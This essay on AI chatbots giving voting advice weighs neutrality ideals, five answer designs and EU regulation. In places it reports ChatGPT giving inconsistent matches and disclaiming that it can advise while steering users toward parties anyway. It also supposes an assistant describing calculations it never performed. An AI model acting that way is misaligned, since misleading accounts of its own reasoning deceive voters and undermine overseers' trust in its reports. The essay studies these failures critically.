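Anderson and Fossen object to the matching model's undefended assumptions and add that staying impartial between parties "is not the same as neutrality". They want developers to disclose those assumptions and either defend them or reconsider the design. An AI company could partly meet this demand by telling the voter in one sentence that the match covers policy but not competence or honesty.

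### Issues that no party disputes

Agonistic theorists, such as Chantal Mouffe and Bonnie Honig, go further. They refuse to equate democracy with existing elections and think citizens should be able to challenge how politicians and the media define the choices. As Anderson and Fossen describe the agonistic complaint, a voting advice application helps people find their way around the political landscape but treats that landscape as given. Voters may know where every party stands and still be too ready to accept the issues presented to them.

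Dutch anarchists made this point in 2006 with their own VAA, "stemijzer" (roughly "voting crowbar", a pun on StemWijzer). It included issues that the mainstream tools had left out, such as NATO membership and free public transport.

Such gaps can arise without bad intentions, because Wahl-O-Mat leaves out statements on which the parties agree. If every party supports NATO membership, a voter who opposes it may get an 80% match without learning that no party shares the view she cares about most. From an agonistic standpoint, the tool has left out the most important fact about her choice.

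If she mentions NATO, an assistant could tell her this. Agonists would answer that people rarely ask for things they have never heard anyone propose. The assistant could therefore ask an open question, such as what she would change that no party is talking about. If it suggested neglected issues itself, somebody would have to select them, and a company that puts its favourite causes before millions of voters is no more neutral than the anarchists were. She still has to choose from the parties on the ballot, so the complaint is a better reason to add information to a match than to withhold the match.

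### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues accept that complete neutrality is impossible. Demanding neutrality already promotes values such as tolerance, the political centre is itself a position, and nobody can foresee all the effects of an answer. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

In a single answer, an assistant can try to be neutral by refusing to answer, giving related information that avoids the question, presenting all reasonable views, or taking a side and labeling its bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's leaning, or come with a published account of its biases. Neutrality could also come from a market with many AI systems that lean in different directions.

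Refusal is safe and easy to understand, but it is unhelpful and takes control away from the user. Fisher and colleagues cite candidate recommendations as a case where treating everyone alike may fall short, because the user needs a personal answer. Mirroring the user's political leaning gives a personal answer but can reinforce existing biases. Mirroring differs from matching, which relies on the voter's stated views rather than her political label.

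This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one answer is as good as another because perfect neutrality is impossible. Epstein and colleagues' invented scores were clearly less neutral than an honest match. But "more neutral" has a definite meaning only after someone chooses a measure. In the example of the 100 voters, replacing silence with accurate advice reduces the number of wrong votes from 17 to none, but it also moves the result 7 votes away from what it would have been without an assistant. Whether that is more neutral depends on which of the two matters more. Fisher and colleagues recommend choosing an approximation of neutrality to suit the context, and for voting advice that choice depends on what one thinks elections are for.

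### What each ideal needs

On the aggregative view, an assistant should use the same procedure for every voter, with accurate inputs and no preference for a party's name. It should not aim to name each party equally often, because that would misdirect 10 of the 100 voters. Staying silent is a failure whenever accurate advice was possible. Equal tone helps, but naming the right party matters more, even if the answer is curt.

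Equal treatment matters most on the deliberative view, because a voter can weigh two positions properly only if she hears a strong case for each. As a secondary measure, Anthropic tracked how often answers acknowledge opposing perspectives. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46%, although some of the prompts asked for one-sided essays, in which a counterargument may be out of place. Stray and colleagues' standard is less suitable for this view than it first appears, because an answer that both sides approve of may challenge neither of them.

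On the autonomy-based view, what neutrality requires depends on whether the concern is authorship or manipulation. The authorship argument supports silence when the assistant knows nothing about the voter, but not when she has asked for a match and will treat it as advice. The concern about manipulation is a reason to use an open procedure. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" describing a system's leanings for each country. For voting advice, it could list how often the assistant names each party and how often a published matching rule would. Such a label would probably help regulators and parties more than voters, since Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can influence people who know about its bias.

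The concern about equal influence comes closest to requiring that an assistant have no effect on the result. Taken literally, that would rule out even accurate advice, which leaves A with 7 fewer votes than silence would. A more workable requirement is that no company should be able to decide which party gains. An unconditional recommendation fails this requirement, but accurate matching meets it because B's gain comes from the views of voters who had been choosing the wrong party.

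An assistant that responds when asked how to vote cannot be neutral about what democracy is for, and none of the three ideals requires it to be. Whether it matches the voter to a candidate or party, presents opposing arguments or refuses, its response reflects some idea of what a voter ought to do. The company can still tell voters which idea it has adopted and let them ask for a different kind of help.

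## Forms of advice between naming a party and refusing

An assistant can give a voter advice that falls between naming a party and refusing to answer. Suppose a voter tells an assistant that she wants lower income tax, a higher minimum wage and more new homes, even on farmland, and that she opposes motorway tolls. She asks which of the three parties on the ballot she should vote for. One of them, Party B, has published nothing about tolls.

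| Issue | Voter | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut income tax | for | for | against | neutral |
| Raise the minimum wage | for | against | for | for |
| Build homes on farmland | for | for | for | against |
| Charge motorway tolls | against | against | unknown | for |

### A ranked list of every party

Under Wahl-O-Mat's scoring rule, Party A gets 6 of 8 points (75%) and Party C gets 3 (37.5%). Party B has 4 points from the other three issues and could get 0, 1 or 2 more for tolls. The voter sees the parties in order, with the table underneath so she can check each score.

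The assistant has to decide how to handle B's missing position on tolls. If it leaves tolls out for B, B scores 4 of 6, or 67%. If it counts B as neutral, B scores 5 of 8, or 62.5%. Both figures look as exact as A's. Giving a range of 50% to 75% is more honest, and it shows the voter that B could match A but not overtake it.

Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) describes how chatbot advice without a fixed rule can be inconsistent and omit a major party. In March 2026, researchers gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of views copied from Hungarian parties' own positions and asked for percentage matches. Given the views of the governing party, Fidesz, ChatGPT reported a 25–35% match with the socialist MSZP one time and 60–70% another. It gave percentages to parties that weren't running but never to the opposition party Tisza, which went on to win a two-thirds majority, as Simon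 notes in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*. A list that omits the eventual winner is useless on any view of elections. ChatGPT may have relied on old text, since Tisza became a major party only in 2024. The test was also small, with ten repetitions of each request.

If the positions are accurate, the main problem on the aggregative view is the equal weights. On the autonomy-based view, the list is fairly safe because the voter can redo the sum. Deliberative democrats would find it thin, though the table shows her that no party offers both the tax cut and the higher minimum wage, and this may prompt her to consider which she wants more.

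### Asking about priorities first

VAAs usually let users double or halve an issue's weight. *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* objects that nobody checks whether users who double a weight mean that the issue matters twice as much to them, but it also considers letting users set every weight themselves unfeasible. An assistant can avoid this problem by asking only about the priorities that could change the result.

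Let the minimum wage count *w* times as much as each other issue, and let *t* be the 0, 1 or 2 points B would get for tolls. A has 6 points whatever *w* is, because it gets nothing for wages. B has 2*w* + 2 + *t*, so B is ahead when

$$2w + t > 4$$

If wages matter more than twice as much to the voter as each other issue, B wins whatever its position on tolls. If wages matter no more than the other issues, A wins or ties. B always beats C, so the assistant can ignore C.

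Few people could say whether wages matter to them "more than twice as much" as tolls, so the assistant can instead ask which of two governments she would prefer, one that raises the minimum wage or one that cuts income tax and rules out tolls. If she picks the first, her match is B. If she picks the second, the assistant can ask whether she would still prefer the tax cut to the higher wage if neither government charged tolls. If so, her match is A. Otherwise, the assistant should tell her that her match depends on B's missing position.

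These questions can also influence her. After considering two governments that differ on wages, she may come to think the election is about wages. *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* suggests taking the weights for issues from voter surveys or from an algorithm that learns how users weigh them. This would spare her the questions, but the match would partly reflect other people's priorities.

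On the aggregative view, asking the voter about her priorities first is a clear improvement, because they are half of the formula. It is also better on the autonomy-based view, as long as the weights are her own. Deliberative democrats get only part of what they want, because she weighs her aims against each other without considering anyone else's.

### The case for and against each party

A third assistant gives the voter the best argument for and against each party, without scores, and lets her decide. She might read that Party A's tax cut would let her keep more of her pay, but that without a higher minimum wage it would do little for low earners, because they don't pay much tax.

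A voter gets six arguments when there are three parties, but she would get thirty for the fifteen parties that sat in the Dutch parliament before the 2025 election, and few people would read them all. The assistant would have to select parties by matching them to her views, and if it doesn't tell her this, she won't know why some are missing.

Someone also has to select the arguments. For *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications* (2026), Van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht asked local politicians how they would do it, in 20 interviews in two large Dutch municipalities between December 2024 and January 2025. Eighteen interviews were with political parties and two with municipal registrars. In 13 interviews, the politicians welcomed arguments for and against each statement in a voting advice application, without party names. In 16 they wanted the parties to supply the arguments, and in only five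 did they want independent experts to do so.

They disagreed about how to choose among the parties' arguments. One politician objected that using the most common ones, which seems neutral, would mean that an argument from a more extreme party never appeared. About half wanted to leave out emotional arguments. The others thought this would misrepresent politics, because party leaders use such arguments on television every night. Many wanted equal numbers for and against, but one noticed that three arguments on each side still looked unequal when one side took up four lines and the other took up three. Van Veggel and colleagues suggest showing a short, equal selection with a menu that opens the full list. An assistant could do the same if it drew on a fixed collection of arguments.

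This design suits the deliberative view best. Aggregative theorists would call it unfinished, because the voter still has to work out which party fits her. On the autonomy-based view, it avoids deference, but the voter cannot easily tell if the selection is slanted.

### Sending the voter to an established tool

The assistant could instead link to StemWijzer or Wahl-O-Mat and explain what the tool does. This still helps the voter and is consistent with the Dutch data protection authority's warning not to use chatbots for voting advice. The tool uses positions the parties have approved and matches her to parties by a rule anyone can check. But she has to start again with a long questionnaire that may not mention tolls, and some voters, probably those least interested in politics, will give up.

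The established tools also have problems. A Cologne court forced Wahl-O-Mat offline during the 2019 European election campaign after a small party complained that users could compare only eight parties at a time (Gemenis 2024, *Artificial intelligence and voting advice applications*). Dutch regulators acted against four voting advice applications that used tracking cookies without consent. *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* (2024) points out that there is no established right answer to how someone should vote. Where two tools exist, they may name different parties, so an assistant that always links to the same one has in effect chosen between them.

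Referral also doesn't remove the concern about one adviser reaching millions of voters, because StemWijzer already has millions of users. StemWijzer's advantage is that parties and researchers can see and dispute its questions. The value of a referral would depend on whether the voter completes the questionnaire under the aggregative view, and on whether the tool explains the issues as well as scoring them under the deliberative view.

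The Dutch politicians were cautious about putting an assistant inside a VAA to explain the statements. In 18 of the 20 interviews they accepted a chatbot that offers only buttons and answers written by people, but in 16 they opposed giving a language model full control over the text. Most of those asked would accept a model that draws only on an approved set of documents. Politicians raised the risk of wrong information in every interview, and one thought a single wrong answer was enough to question whether the tool was suitable.

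The politicians' answers deserve some weight because parties help write municipal VAAs, but politicians also have an interest in controlling what voters read. In 13 interviews, they insisted on writing their parties' positions themselves, and one welcomed the chance to "campaign a little". Van Veggel and colleagues cite research showing that parties' stated positions sometimes differ from how they voted in office. A model that searched voting records might reveal these differences, which would help voters, though politicians may be slow to welcome it.

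### Where there is no tool to recommend

Many elections have no voting advice application (VAA). An American ballot can list a county commissioner, a judge and several local measures, and the candidates may never have been asked a common set of questions. When a voter asks which candidate fits her views, a referral then usually leads to an official site. There she can find the election date, her polling place and the names on her ballot, but not where the candidates stand.

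One alternative is an assistant that answers only from a checked database. The AI voter guide that Californians and Texans rated as trustworthy drew on data from the nonpartisan site Ballotpedia. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* says that the guide's users also reported choices that fitted their policy preferences better than did people who had used their preferred source of information. This is encouraging on the aggregative view, because it suggests that sourced information can help voters match their choices to their preferences even if the assistant doesn't do the matching. The team now plans to test VoteMate, an assistant that works alongside the voter's ballot, and to compare it with leading general models on accuracy and neutrality.

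A database can't supply positions that candidates have never stated. If a candidate for county commissioner has published only a slogan, naming the voter's best match would be mostly guesswork. The assistant can instead tell the voter that the candidate has published only a slogan and suggest two or three questions to send to the campaign.

### A named match with its working shown

The fifth assistant gives the voter a name and the reasoning behind it:

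"On the four issues you mentioned, Party A is closest if they all matter equally to you. Party B is closest if the minimum wage matters more than the tax cut and tolls together. I couldn't find B's position on tolls. I haven't compared the candidates' competence or any other issues."

*A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* calls a method accountable if researchers can interpret and repeat its result, and if one can see what would have to change for a different party to come first. This answer tells the voter in one sentence what would have to change.

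The main danger is that the caution becomes a formality. ChatGPT and Gemini often told Liberties' researchers that no exact calculation was possible but gave percentages anyway, and the researchers suspect that such disclaimers make the numbers more credible. A useful warning has to include something specific, such as which missing position could change the voter's result. The assistant may also describe a calculation it never did. A developer could prevent this by having the model fill in the table and an ordinary program compute the scores, though a wrong entry would still produce a wrong match.

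This is the best of the five designs on the aggregative view, especially if the assistant first asks about the voter's priorities. A deliberative democrat would want the assistant to present the opposing arguments before it names a party. On the autonomy-based view, the match is acceptable as advice, but the assistant has to state the conditions in the same sentence as the party because some voters will read only the first line.

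| Design | Aggregative view | Deliberative view | Autonomy-based view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Good if positions are right | Weak, since it gives few reasons | Good, since she can check it |
| Priorities first | Better than equal weights | Partial, since only her own aims count | Good if the questions don't lead her |
| Arguments on each side | Unfinished | Best | Depends on who selects them |
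| Referral | Good if she completes it | Depends on the tool | Good, since the method is public |
| Named match with working | Best | Good after the arguments | Acceptable as advice |

### Testing before or after release

Simon, writing for Liberties, proposes that companies should not give personalised voting advice unless it meets high standards of accuracy, transparency, consistency and accountability. Until it does, assistants should refer voters to official election sites or trusted VAAs. A ranked list or a named match would therefore have to meet those standards first.

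Erikson would leave the advice available and regulate its harms. She wants platforms, including chatbots, to disclose when and how political advertisers have targeted a user. Companies would have to write internal policies on voting advice, and independent auditors would check the policies, the safeguards and the quality of the advice. In countries without a suitable oversight agency, governments or companies could fund universities and civil society groups to do the audits, or companies could be required to hire outside auditors. She doesn't expect many voters to read the results, but thinks press coverage would push companies to improve.

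Both proposals require someone to measure the advice, but they differ on whether an assistant may match voters to parties before that happens. Under Liberties' rule, a voter in a county with no VAA gets no match, even if the assistant would have given her a good one. Erikson's proposal lets her have a match that may be badly wrong, and the audit may come after she has voted. The choice depends on how bad untested advice is and what voters would use instead. In Hungary, ChatGPT's failure to recognise Tisza voters is a strong argument for testing first, particularly as voters there could use a VAA called Voksmonitor.

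The Hungarian study also suggests that testing during a campaign is practical. The researchers worked from a draft questionnaire dated 16 March, tested both assistants on 23 and 24 March, and published preliminary results on 7 April, before the election. Three weeks is short enough for a regulator to require a test before an assistant gives matches in a national election. Testing for thousands of local contests would be much harder.

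A regulator would also have to decide what counts as accurate. One measure is how often a tool names the party its users already expected. *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* defends this measure as a way to catch tools that do little better than chance, but concedes that a tool that always matched users' expectations would teach them nothing.

### Standards for the makers of voting tools

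Developers of voting advice applications (VAAs) have had voluntary standards for over a decade. The Lausanne Declaration on Voting Advice Applications came out of a meeting of about 30 political scientists in Lausanne in May 2013. According to *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence*, article 4.2 says makers should take care that their design doesn't systematically favour a party or candidate. Article 5.1 states that VAAs assume agreement on issues can measure how close a voter is to a party or candidate, and that they should ideally make this assumption visible. Article 5.4 requires makers to document the matching algorithm and explain it clearly to users.

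An assistant could satisfy article 5.1 with one sentence. Researchers can test whether it meets article 4.2 by giving it equal numbers of profiles for each party. Article 5.4 is hard to meet unless an ordinary program, rather than the language model, computes the scores.

Marschall, Fivaz and colleagues, in *Quality Standards of Voting Advice Applications*, describe the declaration as the only attempt so far to set quality standards for VAAs, but consider it "largely outdated" now that chatbots exist. They want a new framework but don't yet offer one. Even an updated declaration would bind only the developers who chose to follow it, and general AI companies have never been part of the VAA community.

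### What EU law covers

The AI Act, one of two European Union laws that may apply, treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence an election or how people vote. Its developer must then manage risks, document the system and achieve suitable accuracy, among other duties. These duties resemble the standards Liberties wants. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists as high-risk AI systems that compare a voter's views with parties' positions and present the closest match, but not neutral chatbots that election authorities use to tell voters when and where to vote. Wahl-O-Mat is probably outside this part of the Act, because a fixed scoring rule written by people is unlikely to count as AI.

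General assistants are harder to classify, because nobody builds them mainly to influence elections. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose chatbot as out of scope if it has sufficient safeguards, such as clearly replying that it can't give voting advice. A chatbot without such a safeguard may count as a voting advice tool. The organisation welcomes this but complains that the draft makes the point hard to find and doesn't make clear how far it extends.

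In the Hungarian results, ChatGPT often stated that it couldn't advise the user and then guided her towards particular parties anyway. If the statement alone were enough, a company could avoid high-risk status with a disclaimer that protects nobody. If regulators look at the whole conversation, an assistant that refuses once and recommends a party three messages later could be high-risk. Of the five designs, referral is probably out of scope, while the ranked list and the named match closely resemble the Commission's example of a high-risk system. Giving arguments for and against each party falls somewhere in between. A company that wants to avoid the extra duties therefore has a reason to choose referral or refusal, even if it could match users to parties accurately.

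None of this applies yet. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, but even these will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Companies replace their models so often that an assistant may not keep this exemption for long, but they could dispute which updates count as significant.

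Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have separate duties to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, including risks to democratic processes, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. These duties cover the model's risks as a whole and don't specify how an assistant should answer someone who asks which party to vote for.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, sets obligations according to a service's size rather than its purpose. When Liberties published its preliminary results in April, it was unclear whether a chatbot could count as a search engine. The Commission settled this for ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 by designating it a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*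 reports that the Commission based this on ChatGPT answering users' questions partly by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. It must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, or face fines of up to 6% of its global annual turnover.

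OpenAI could try to meet this obligation with any of the five designs, or by refusing to advise. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many of the open questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

Other assistants may come under the Digital Services Act as part of a larger service. The Commission indicated in 2025 that the Act could cover large AI models if they were part of a service it had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. That could include the AI answers in Google Search and Grok's answers on X, but a standalone assistant such as Claude would need enough European users of its own. Under the AI Act, a small AI voting tool like the Dutch keus.nl would clearly be high-risk from December 2027, because its whole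 purpose is to match voters with parties. A general assistant might not be, even though it advises far more people.
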